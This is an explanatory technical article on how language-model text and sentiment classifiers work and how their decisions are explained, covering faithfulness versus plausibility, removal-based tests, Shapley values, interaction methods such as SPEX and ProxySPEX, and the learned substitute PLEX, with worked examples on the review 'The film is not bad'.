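# Explaining how large language models classify text and judge sentiment

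## How language models classify text, and what an explanation has to show

Text classification means assigning a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, a classifier might label a news story by topic, route a support request to a department, or mark a post as "hateful" or "acceptable". When the categories are opinions, usually "positive" and "negative" and sometimes "neutral", the task is called sentiment analysis. Companies and researchers now use large language models for much of this work. These models are neural networks trained on huge collections of text to predict missing or upcoming words. They compute a label through millions or billions of arithmetic operations, and the label doesn't show which parts of the text affected the result, or how.

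Researchers have several kinds of methods for explaining these labels. Some score the words of the text, some ask the model for its reasons, and others search the model's internal numbers for ideas a person would recognise, or rebuild the model around such ideas. How much of the decision each method explains depends partly on how the model produces the label.

### From a review to a label

A classifier might have to label the review "The film is not bad" as positive or negative. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information between positions, so the numbers for "bad" come to depend on the "not" before it. A token's list of numbers at a given layer is called its hidden state.

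What happens at the top of the stack depends on the set-up. A *fine-tuned classifier* is a pretrained language model that someone has trained further on labelled texts, so that it outputs one of a fixed set of labels. The usual choice is an encoder, such as BERT or its successor RoBERTa, in which every token can draw on the tokens to its left and to its right. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, follows the standard recipe: attach a small linear layer, the "head", to the final hidden state of a special marker token that stands for the whole text, then train everything together on labelled examples. If $h$ is that hidden state, the head computes one raw score, or logit, for each label, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

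$$z = Wh + b, \qquad p(\text{positive}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{pos}}}}{e^{z_{\text{pos}}} + e^{z_{\text{neg}}}}$$

Logits of 0.9 for "positive" and −0.5 for "negative" give a probability of about 0.8, and the review comes out positive.

Decoders, such as GPT and Llama, can also be fine-tuned. In a decoder, each token draws only on the tokens before it, so in "not bad" the hidden state of "not" contains nothing about "bad". Only the last position can draw on the whole review, so the classification head usually goes there. Larger models can perform better. *Advancing Single and Multi-task Text Classification through Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that a fully fine-tuned Llama3-70B outperformed RoBERTa-large.

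A *prompted classifier* needs no further training. A general language model receives the review together with an instruction and writes the label as its answer. Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, describe that answer as the permitted label $y$ to which the model, its weights unchanged, gives the highest probability after reading the instruction and the text $x$:

$$\text{label} = \underset{y}{\arg\max}\; p(y \mid \text{instruction},\, x)$$

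The formula simplifies what a prompted model does. The model's last hidden state yields a logit for every token in a vocabulary of many thousands, rather than two outputs from a classification head. The token "positive" is only one of these, so the prompt has to restrict the answer to the permitted labels. The instruction is also part of the input, so an explanation of a prompted classifier may have to account for the wording of both the request and the review.

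Many prompted classifiers write out some reasoning before the label. The label then depends on text that the model has just produced, and its overall probability is an average over everything the model might have written on the way:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

where $z$ is the reasoning. Guo and colleagues compared seven prompting strategies, from a bare answer to long deliberation, across ten models and five datasets. Plain step-by-step reasoning typically added 1 to 3 percent on the larger models, while many strategies used 10 to 100 times as many tokens. If accuracy hardly changes when the reasoning goes, one should hesitate before treating the reasoning as a record of how the label came about, though accuracy alone cannot settle that.

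### The usual test sets, and how the two set-ups compare

This research often uses four datasets. SST-2, drawn from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, contains sentences and phrases from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. IMDb contains 50,000 full-length film reviews with the same two labels. Yelp contains reviews of restaurants and other businesses, and has one version with two labels and another with one to five stars. AG News contains news items on four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology.

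SST-2 phrases are much shorter than IMDb reviews, which matters for explanation. Valdes Gonzalez's GPT-4o requests averaged 73 tokens on SST-2 and 333 on IMDb, including the instruction. Three highlighted words can cover much of an SST-2 phrase but very little of an IMDb review.

The same study compared fine-tuned encoders with two prompted models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on three of these sets. It used macro-F1, an accuracy-like score that weights every label equally. Claude scored highest on IMDb, with 96.5 against 94.8 for RoBERTa. On SST-2, BERT and Claude tied at 94.4, though Claude reached that score only with worked examples in its prompt. On AG News, RoBERTa scored 94.6 and the best prompted run scored 91.4.

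Those prompted models are more than a year old, but fine-tuning is still useful. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, took 46 English test sets from recent papers and replaced each paper's own predictor with Jev, a commercial model built to answer questions with fixed options. With a prompt alone, Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 of the 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where the original method had trained on the paper's labels. With 500 labelled examples per task plus a validation set, light fine-tuning of the open decoder Qwen3.8-27B closed a median 97 percent of the gap between prompted Jev and the original methods, and fine-tuned encoders closed 59 percent.

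In 18 of the 34 cases where Jev scored lower, they traced the shortfall mainly to an annotators' convention that isn't clear from the label's name. In one hate-speech collection, for instance, "Incitement to Violence" also covers posts that promote hate groups. A classifier trained on those labels can learn this convention, so an accurate explanation of its decision may point to words that look wrong to anyone who knows only the label's name.

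Neutral texts cause a related difficulty. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?*, found that several prompted models did much better on Turkish shop reviews when the only choices were positive and negative. When neutral was also a choice, the models tended to label neutral reviews as positive or negative. People would disagree about how to label a phrase like "not bad".

### What an outsider can see

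Someone who has the model's weights can see every hidden state, every logit, and the gradients, which measure how much a logit would change if one of the input numbers changed slightly. They can also overwrite a hidden state and run the rest of the model from there. Organisations that fine-tune their own encoder have this access, and so does anyone who downloads an open-weight decoder.

Other services return only probabilities. Jev belongs to a new class of products called "typed decision models", which take a text and a question and return a probability for each option. Cloudflare's Clef (whose weights are open), OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions and a Microsoft model offer the same kind of interface. The probabilities can be coarse. Jev rounds to two decimals, and Šuppa and Kopčan found that on CLINC150, a collection of user requests, rounding reduced the right answer's probability to zero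 for 1.8 percent of the items they used for calibration. Rounding can also hide a word's effect when someone tests a classifier by deleting words. If a deletion lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.996, the service reports 1.00 both times, and the word seems to have no effect.

Access to a model is most limited when only its text output is available. Many programming interfaces to large models return only the written answer, or a proxy for likelihood that, as Valdes Gonzalez points out, does not compare well across versions or providers. An outsider can still ask the same question a hundred times and count how often each answer appears, but this costs a hundred times as much as asking once.

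Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that gradient-based methods are "nearly impossible" to use on large models because the models are so big and often closed. This is right for closed models but too strong for open ones, since researchers have already run word-scoring methods on Llama 2 and Mistral 7B.

The difference in access matters because a model's hidden states can hold information that its written answer leaves out. *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on open models of seven to eight billion parameters. When the task was to spot legal text in source code, asking the model gave 80.3 percent accuracy, while a small classifier trained on hidden states reached 92.3 percent. Part of the gap comes from training, since the classifier learned from labelled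 examples and the prompted model had none, but the hidden states must still have held enough information to tell the texts apart.

### Faithful or merely convincing

Suppose a classifier labels the review "The film is not bad" as positive. Most people would accept the explanation that it did so because "not bad" is mild praise. That explanation would be just as convincing, but false, if the classifier had instead relied on the review's length, having learned during training that very short reviews tend to be favourable.

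Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's *plausibility*, which is how convincing it is to people, from its *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but not faithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes that the accompanying explanation gives the actual basis for the prediction.

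Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement cannot test whether an explanation is faithful. People who could tell whether it matched the model's workings would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with the reasons annotators mark in a text also fails, because a faithful method must explain wrong predictions too, and the model may have reached those for reasons no annotator would give. Showing that users make better decisions with an explanation does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the predictions with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, but the highlights would not explain how the model works.

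Researchers still sometimes confuse plausibility with faithfulness. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, compared three ways of scoring words on DistilBERT, a small encoder fine-tuned on SST-2, and rated a gradient-based method highest for faithfulness because it highlighted words like "wonderful" and "engaging", which agree with human intuition. That agreement is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. If the classifier had relied on punctuation, a method that correctly showed this would have been rated lowest.

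The problem is worse when models write their own explanations. Agarwal and colleagues argue that training on vast amounts of human text, and then on human approval, enables a model to give reasons that sound right whether or not they determined its answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to be unfaithful to the model in some cases, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and set of inputs.

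### Measuring faithfulness by removing words

We can test an explanation without asking anyone's opinion by deleting the words it cites. If those words produced the label, the model's output should change. *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), turned this idea into two widely used measures. In what follows, $m(x)$ is the probability that the model gives its predicted label on the full text $x$, and $r$ is the words the explanation cites.

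$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is how much the predicted label's probability falls when the cited words are removed. A large fall suggests that those words mattered. Sufficiency is how much the probability falls when only the cited words are kept. A small fall is good because it means those words are enough for the prediction on their own. Either measure is negative when the model is more confident on the shortened text than on the full text.

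Suppose the classifier gives these probabilities for the film review. The numbers are invented, and the words "The film is" stay in place throughout as neutral background.

| Text given to the classifier | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| The film is | 0.5 |
| The film is not | 0.4 |
| The film is bad | 0.1 |
| The film is not bad | 0.8 |

An explanation that cites "not" has a comprehensiveness of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and a sufficiency of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. One that cites "bad" has a comprehensiveness of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and a sufficiency of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. On both measures "not" is the better explanation. (The figures swap places because, with only two words in play, removing one is the same as keeping the other.)

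If the explanation cites both words, sufficiency becomes 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, a perfect score, but comprehensiveness drops to 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, less than half the score for "not" alone. The fuller explanation scores lower on comprehensiveness because deleting both words leaves the classifier undecided, whereas deleting only "not" leaves text that plainly condemns the film.

The effects of "not" and "bad" depend on each other. Starting from 0.5, "not" alone lowers the probability by 0.1 and "bad" alone lowers it by 0.4. If these effects added up, the probability for the full five-word review would be 0.0, but it is 0.8. Negation therefore violates the assumption that parts of the input contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption as the basis on which people treat highlighted words as explanations, but they do not endorse it.

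In the same example, deleting either "not" or "bad" takes the probability of "positive" below one half, which flips the label to "negative". Someone with narrower access, who sees only one fixed answer per text, cannot tell 0.1 from 0.4, so the two words look equally important. Randomly sampling a hundred answers for each version would show the difference, with around 10 positive answers for one and around 40 for the other.

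Faithfulness and plausibility do differ on real reviews. DeYoung and colleagues used several methods to score the words of film reviews for a classifier built on BERT. They deleted the top-ranked 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens in turn and averaged the results. They also measured how well each ranking agreed with the passages human annotators had marked.

| Source of the word scores | Agreement with annotators (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
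|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME, which deletes words and fits a simple model to the results, agreed with the annotators barely more than chance, but it was the best at finding words whose removal changed the classifier's output. Attention weights agreed well with the annotators but were poor at finding those words. The removal test somewhat favors LIME, because LIME's scores come from the same kind of deletion.

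The removal measures can also contradict one another. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey by Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), cites work in which the explanations that needed the fewest deletions to flip a label could have the worst sufficiency. Deleting words also makes a text unnatural, and a language model may react to that rather than to the loss of the words themselves. A good score on a removal test is therefore evidence that an explanation is faithful, but not proof.

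### One prediction or the whole model, added on or built in

The explanations discussed so far are *local*, because each accounts for one prediction. A *global* explanation describes how the model behaves across many inputs, for example which words sway it in general or what its layers encode. Combining local explanations does not automatically give a global one. The word "not" raises the score of "not bad" and would presumably lower that of "not good", so its average effect could be near zero even though it decides both reviews.

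*Post-hoc* methods try to explain a finished classifier. The alternative is to build a classifier whose workings people can follow from the start. In one such design, the first stage selects a snippet of the text and the second assigns the label from that snippet alone. DeYoung and colleagues regard the snippets as faithful by construction, because the second stage receives nothing else. The four models of this kind that they tried scored between 0.75 and 0.92 on film reviews, against 0.97 for the classifier in the table above, though they differ from it in more than readability. The snippets show which words reached the second stage, but they don't explain why the first stage picked them.

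Jacovi and Goldberg argue that models described as "inherently interpretable" should face the same tests as any other, because that description is unproven until someone checks it. Several experiments around 2019 cast doubt on whether attention weights are inherently interpretable, as had been thought because they seem to show which words a model relies on.

### Old methods and new ones

Many of the methods now used on language models were first developed for smaller or simpler models. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces LIME and Shapley values, a scheme from game theory for dividing credit among words, from general machine learning to BERT-style encoders, where they explain predictions such as the sentiment of tweets. Gradients, relevance propagation and attention maps also predate today's large models, as do probes, which are small classifiers trained on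 hidden states to test what those states encode. Concept bottlenecks, which force a prediction through a layer of named concepts, came from image recognition. Other methods need a model that can write. Agarwal and colleagues list three kinds of explanation that a model can give of its own output: the words it names as important, a change to the text that it expects would alter the label, and reasoning in steps. A RoBERTa classifier with two outputs can't produce any of these. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a few active features out of many, and tools that translate hidden states into sentences both need access to hidden states that are rich enough to be worth analysing. With a closed model that returns only text, researchers can either change the input and observe the output, or ask the model for an explanation.

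## Scoring words by removing them: Shapley values for language models and a cheaper learned substitute

A removal test deletes words to check an existing explanation. Deleting words can also produce an explanation, by scoring how much each word contributes to the output. Researchers call these scores an attribution. The method works on closed models as well as open ones because it needs no access to weights or hidden states.

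### Leave-one-out and LIME

The simplest method, called leave-one-out or occlusion, deletes one word at a time and records how far the probability of the predicted label falls. In the invented example "The film is not bad", the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.1 without "not" and to 0.4 without "bad". The scores are therefore 0.7 and 0.4, the same as the two words' comprehensiveness. A review of $n$ words takes only $n + 1$ runs of the model.

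These scores correctly describe the effect of each single deletion, but they don't divide the prediction between the words. The text "The film is" gets 0.5, so "not" and "bad" together raise the probability by 0.3, while their scores add up to 1.1. Deleting either word destroys the phrase "not bad", so the loss of the phrase is counted in both scores. Leave-one-out scores can also be too low. If a review calls a film "wonderful" and "superb", deleting either word may change nothing because the other remains, and both would then score about zero even if the pair decides the label.

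LIME, which dates from 2016, deletes several words at once. It makes many copies of the text with random words missing, runs the classifier on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then fits a linear model to the results:

$$f(z) \approx \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, $f(z)$ is the classifier's probability, and the coefficient $\beta_i$ is the word's score.

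The user's choice of weights can decide whether "bad" matters. If all four possible texts in the running example have equal weight, the best fit gives "not" a score of 0.3 and "bad" a score of 0. If the text with both words missing has almost no weight, the scores approach 0.7 and 0.4, the same as leave-one-out. The equal-weight fit is also poor. It misses the true probability by 0.2 on all four texts, because no sum of separate word effects can reproduce a negation.

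LIME needs a probability to fit, which a prompted model that returns only text doesn't provide. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) adapts LIME by replacing the probability with a distance. The method makes small changes to a prompt, measures how far the model's output shifts from the original, and fits a weighted linear model to those shifts. The researchers tried it on GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and Claude 2.1. Because it scores every word of the prompt, it can show the influence of the instruction as well as the influence of the review.

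### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a payoff among players who cooperate. When the method is applied to text, the words are the players and the classifier's probability is the payoff. The method starts with all the words removed, adds them back one at a time in some order, and records how much each one changes the probability. Each word returns to its original place in the sentence, regardless of when it is added. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders.

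| Order of arrival | Change when "not" arrives | Change when "bad" arrives |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4 |
| "bad", then "not" | 0.8 − 0.1 = +0.7 | 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0 |

The two scores add up to 0.3, which is exactly the 0.8 for the full review minus the 0.5 for the bare text. In general, for a text whose $n$ words form the set $N$, the Shapley value of word $i$ is

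$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $v(S)$ is the classifier's probability when only the words in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ arrive before word $i$.

This formula is appealing because it is the only one that satisfies four rules, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sets out. The scores must add up to the total change (efficiency). Words that always have the same effect must get the same score (symmetry). A word that never changes anything must get zero (the dummy rule). If two payoffs are added together, each word's score for the combined payoff must equal the sum of its scores for the two (linearity). Leave-one-out breaks the efficiency rule, as the total of 1.1 showed.

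The rules guarantee that the credit is divided fairly, but the score of 0 for "bad" is a reason to doubt that dividing credit among single words describes the classifier well.

### What a score of zero hides

"Bad" lowers the probability by 0.4 when it is added alone and raises it by 0.4 when "not" is already there, so its average score is 0. A word with no effect in any context would also score 0. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell these cases apart and would probably conclude that the classifier ignored "bad".

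We can recover what the average loses by measuring the interaction between the words, which is how much their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. With the definition that Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) use in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, the interaction of the two words is

$$v(\text{not, bad}) - v(\text{not}) - v(\text{bad}) + v(\text{neither}) = 0.8 - 0.4 - 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.8$$

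So "not" contributes −0.1 on its own, "bad" contributes −0.4, and the pair contributes +0.8. This explains the label much better because it separates the negative effect of each word from the strongly positive effect of combining them. The Shapley value splits the 0.8 evenly between the two words, which turns −0.1 into 0.3 and −0.4 into 0.

### The cost of every subset

The exact formula needs the classifier's output for every subset of the words. Two words have 4 subsets, but 20 words have $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576, and each further word doubles the number. At a hundred classifications a second, a 20-word review would take almost three hours. No hardware could finish the calculation for a full-length IMDb review. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which applies Shapley values to language models that read financial text, describes this computational burden as a notable limitation.

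In practice people estimate the values from a sample of subsets. The best-known estimator, KernelSHAP, from the SHAP framework, fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs, as LIME does, but it weights the subsets so that fitting all of them gives exactly the Shapley values. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* that these weights favour very small and very large subsets, where the effect of a single word is easiest to see. They add that an accurate estimate can still need thousands of runs for each input.

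With fewer runs, the estimate depends on chance. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023) reports that repeating the estimate with a different random seed often gave top-ranked words that overlapped little, especially on longer texts. Since the classifier has not changed, these differing rankings cannot all be faithful to it.

### When the model samples its answer

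The Shapley formula also assumes that each subset of words has a single fixed value. A prompted model that samples its answer breaks this assumption, because it may label the same text "positive" on one run and "negative" on the next. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) worked out which of Shapley's rules still hold for such models.

The efficiency rule fails when the same partial text gets different values while scoring different words. The rule normally holds because each partial text's value enters the total twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels out. In the running example, the probability for "The film is not" raises the score of "not" and lowers the score of "bad". If someone estimates this probability from a hundred sampled answers each time, and gets 50 positive answers when scoring "not" but 40 when scoring "bad", the scores are 0.35 and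 0, which add up to 0.35 instead of 0.3.

Naudot and colleagues restore the rule by caching the first result for each subset and reusing it wherever that subset comes up again. If the stored value is 0.5, "not" gets 0.35, "bad" gets −0.05, and the total is exactly 0.3. The random error is still there, but it now pushes the two scores in opposite directions, so checking the sum no longer detects it. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make the model look less random than it is in use. Averaging more answers per subset shrinks the error but doesn't guarantee that the scores add up to the correct total. A classifier that outputs its label probabilities directly avoids the problem, as long as it doesn't write out sampled reasoning first.

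Caching also reduces the number of model calls, from 10,240 to 1,024 for ten words or other input features. That is still a lot for one explanation, so Naudot and colleagues also tried a sliding window. The program computes Shapley values over all subsets of the features in the window, say three neighbouring ones, while keeping every feature outside it in place. It then moves the window along by one feature and repeats, and finally averages each feature's scores. With ten features and a window of three, this takes about 64 calls. A window of one is the same as leave-one-out, and a window as long as the text gives the full Shapley value.

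What the window gives up is both efficiency and symmetry. Naudot and colleagues prove this with an artificial case of four features, a, b, c and d. The payoff is 1 if exactly a and b are present, 1 if exactly b and c are present, 2 if all four are, and 0 otherwise. Features a and c play identical roles, so they should get the same score. With a window of two, they don't:

| Feature | Exact Shapley value | Sliding window of two |
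|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| b | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| c | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| d | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Total | 2.00 | 3.25 |

(The window scores printed in the paper are lower, at 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, because that calculation leaves out the features outside the window, contrary to the paper's own algorithm. Both rules fail either way.)

In a review, the method can score words wrongly when a negation is several words away from the word it modifies. If the two never share a window, the method deletes each one only while the other is present, so it double-counts their combined effect, as leave-one-out does.

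Naudot and colleagues then measured the trade-off on GPT-4.1 mini. They gave the model lists of 4 to 10 symptoms, asked for the likeliest disease, and treated each symptom as a feature. The payoff of a subset was how similar in meaning the model's answer to that subset was to its answer to the full list. They compared each method's scores with those of the uncached Shapley calculation. As the number of symptoms grew, the cached version's agreement with the uncached one was the steadiest, leave-one-out's fluctuated the most, and that of a window of three fell in between. Running time grew exponentially with the number of symptoms for the cached and uncached calculations, and roughly linearly for leave-one-out and the window.

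The experiment compares each shortcut with the uncached calculation, whose results vary randomly because it samples the model afresh each time. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from this variation and not from the shortcuts. The experiment also measures only how close each method comes to the Shapley value, not how close it comes to the actual reasons for the model's output.

### Scoring groups of words in long reviews

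Many estimators of word interactions can handle only about 20 inputs, because they check every possible pair, triple and so on. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) raises this limit to about a thousand. Its motivating example is "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" positive scores, although both sound negative. SPEX instead gives the positive score to the pair "never fails".

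SPEX writes the classifier's output as a sum of terms, one for each set of words $T$:

$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

Here $S$ is the set of words left in the text. Each term keeps its sign if an even number of the words in $T$ are present and changes sign if the number is odd. In the running example, the terms are 0.45 for the empty set, −0.15 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 0.2 for the pair. With both words present, they add up to 0.45 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.8, the correct value.

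A text of a hundred words has about $10^{30}$ such terms, so the method works only if nearly all of them are close to zero. Kang and colleagues found that they usually are. To find the few large terms without checking the rest, the researchers use an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering a message sent over a noisy line. They use the code to choose which words to mask in each run, then identify the sets of words that matter from the pattern of changes in the output.

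The tests of SPEX used a DistilBERT classifier fine-tuned for film reviews and Llama models that answered questions about documents. They measured how well an explanation predicts the model's output when random words are missing, using $R^2$, the share of the variation in the output that the explanation accounts for. In the running example, single-word scores reach an $R^2$ of only 0.36, and adding the pair raises it to 1. On long inputs, SPEX improved on single-word methods by up to 20 percent.

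This takes about 20,000 model runs for a text of a hundred words. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut that number roughly tenfold with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large group of words interacts, its smaller subgroups usually do too. Gradient-boosted trees, which are sums of many small decision trees, are good at learning this kind of pattern. *ProxySPEX* therefore runs the classifier on randomly masked copies of the text, trains the trees to predict the classifier's outputs, and reads the interactions off the trees. On IMDb reviews of 256 to 512 words, explanations with about 200 terms were as faithful as those with the full set. Across four datasets, the explanations were about 15 to 25 percent more faithful than those of a single-word linear model. The experiments still used between about 4,000 and 37,000 masked copies per review, depending on its length and the setting.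 That many runs are practical for a small encoder on one's own machine, but unaffordable for a large commercial model that charges for every call.

Thies and colleagues improved the step from trees to interactions. Their method, ProxySHAP, computes the trees' interactions exactly and much faster, and can then correct for the trees' own errors. Across 54 datasets of text, images, tables and other data, its results were closer than ProxySPEX's to the mathematically defined interaction values, which the researchers could often compute exactly only for small inputs. They advise using the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 parts, since it becomes noisy on longer ones.

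An explanation can get a high $R^2$ just by describing how the classifier handles text with many words missing. If each word of a 400-word review has an even chance of staying, almost every copy keeps between 170 and 230 words, and none of these copies reads like a review. Reassuringly, ProxySPEX also did better when Butler and colleagues removed only the most influential words from an otherwise intact text.

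Interactions between words can show mistakes that single-word scores miss. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a changed version of the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. Asked whether it was true or false that you should not pull the lever, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1 percent of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found that both occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer. This is consistent with the model matching the text to the familiar puzzle and giving the familiar answer, although a group of four words cannot prove it. Both SPEX and ProxySPEX leave people with a long list of interactions to interpret, a limitation their developers acknowledge.

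### PLEX: learning to predict the scores

All the methods so far run the classifier again for each new text. An alternative is to compute scores once for a set of training texts, then train a small network to predict the scores for new texts. The 2023 study of unstable Shapley estimates did this for text classifiers, and Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues report a 60-fold speed-up for its method.

Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025), in *PLEX*, use information that the classifier has already computed. They reasoned that words which matter to the label should have hidden states similar to that of the marker token, from which a BERT-style classifier computes the label. Raw distances between the hidden states turned out to be too crude a guide, so they trained a network to sharpen the relationship. The training goes as follows:

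1. Take about 400 sentences for each label and score every word with LIME or SHAP.
2. Run the fine-tuned classifier on each sentence, and save the hidden states of the marker and of every word.
3. Pass the marker's hidden state and one word's hidden state through the same small network, which shrinks each to 64 numbers. (Two copies of a network with shared weights are called a Siamese network.)
4. Measure the cosine similarity of the two outputs, a number between −1 and 1. This is the predicted score.
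5. Adjust the network to bring the prediction closer to the LIME or SHAP score.

The quantity that training reduces is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,|s_w|\,\bigl|\text{sim}(e_{\text{marker}}, e_w) - s_w\bigr|$$

where $s_w$ is the word's LIME or SHAP score, $e_{\text{marker}}$ and $e_w$ are the network's two outputs, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The factor $|s_w|$ makes errors on strongly scored words count most. After training, explaining a new sentence takes one run of the classifier and one pass through the small network, with no deletions.

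The paper's title refers to large language models, but the classifiers are encoders with 110 to 355 million parameters. One BERT model labels tweets with one of six emotions, and another labels Reddit posts as depressed or not. Two RoBERTa models detect fake news, one of them specifically about COVID-19. The method needs hidden states, so it cannot explain a closed model.

PLEX took 0.52 seconds to explain a short sentence, against 5.67 seconds for LIME or SHAP with only 256 altered copies. For long sentences on the largest model, it used about 3,600 times less computation than LIME or SHAP did with 4,096 copies. But preparing a LIME-trained version takes about seven hours per task. Compared with LIME or SHAP at 256 copies a sentence, PLEX would have to explain roughly 4,900 short sentences to save that much time, and it has to be trained again for each new classifier.

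The abstract reports more than 92 percent agreement with LIME and SHAP, but the detailed results are more mixed. On the emotion task, PLEX and LIME ranked the same word first almost 80 percent of the time, while their top two words overlapped by 55 percent and their top three by about 50 percent. That is far better than chance on tweets that average 22 words, though the methods still often disagreed about the second and third words. On the depression task, Rahulamathavan and colleagues compared only the signs of the PLEX and SHAP scores, which show whether a word counted for or against the label. The signs matched for more than 75 percent of all words, and for 91 to 98 percent once they dropped words with scores near zero, but the two methods could still differ widely on how much each word mattered.

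In what they call a stress test, they also deleted the one to four words that each method ranked highest and measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell. The decline for PLEX closely followed those for LIME and SHAP, and was steeper for some emotions. The same team, Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, reported exact figures for a closely related method in *PFLex*. Their emotion classifier started at 93 percent accuracy. Deleting LIME's top word from each tweet reduced this to 19.77 percent, and deleting PFLex's top word reduced it to 34.20 percent, so the learned substitute produced about four fifths of LIME's drop. LIME's result is close to the 17 percent expected from guessing among six equally common emotions, so a single word carries nearly all the information that the classifier uses. This makes the dataset easy to explain, and reviews that depend on negation or on several mild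 remarks would be a harder test.

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues have since trained a score predictor for much larger models, which answer questions about images. It reads the hidden states of the whole input together, whereas PLEX compares one word at a time with the marker. The new predictor was 187 times faster than KernelSHAP, with little loss in accuracy. This suggests that learned substitutes can work beyond small encoders, although the task wasn't text classification.

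### What agreement with LIME and SHAP can prove

High agreement shows that PLEX reproduces the scores of the method it was trained on, so it is evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that that method is faithful. If PLEX reproduced SHAP's scores perfectly, it would give "bad" a score of 0 in "The film is not bad" and hide the interaction between "not" and "bad", just as SHAP does. Rahulamathavan and colleagues similarly say that PFLex, which they trained on LIME's scores, may inherit LIME's biases.

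LIME deletes words from the sentence it is explaining and observes how the classifier's output changes. PLEX only predicts what LIME would have found, based on sentences seen in training, so it has no measurement that would reveal when a new review affects the classifier in an unusual way. PLEX's scores can occasionally be better than those it learned from, because LIME and sampled SHAP scores contain random noise, and a network that learns from thousands of them can average some of it out. This may be why deleting PLEX's top words sometimes hurt accuracy more. The stress test is better evidence for PLEX than the agreement figures, because it checks PLEX's scores against the classifier's behavior rather than against another explanation.

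*Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (2026), a McMaster University study published in JMIR Medical Informatics, shows that two good attributions may agree only slightly. It examines a BioLinkBERT classifier fine-tuned to judge whether medical studies used rigorous methods. The researchers explained the classifier's predictions for 200 studies, deliberately including many on which it was unsure. Their methods included a version of SHAP that groups tokens so that the model needs fewer runs, and integrated gradients, which replaces the text with blank padding, moves back to the real input in small steps, and adds up the gradients along the way.

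The removal test progressively masked the highest-scored tokens and averaged the resulting change in probability, so a higher number means a more faithful ranking. SHAP reached 0.222 and integrated gradients 0.225, a difference well within the margin of error. Yet the correlation between the two methods' token scores was only 0.367. A substitute trained to copy either method would therefore look poor if judged by its agreement with the other, even though the test doesn't show that either method is more faithful.

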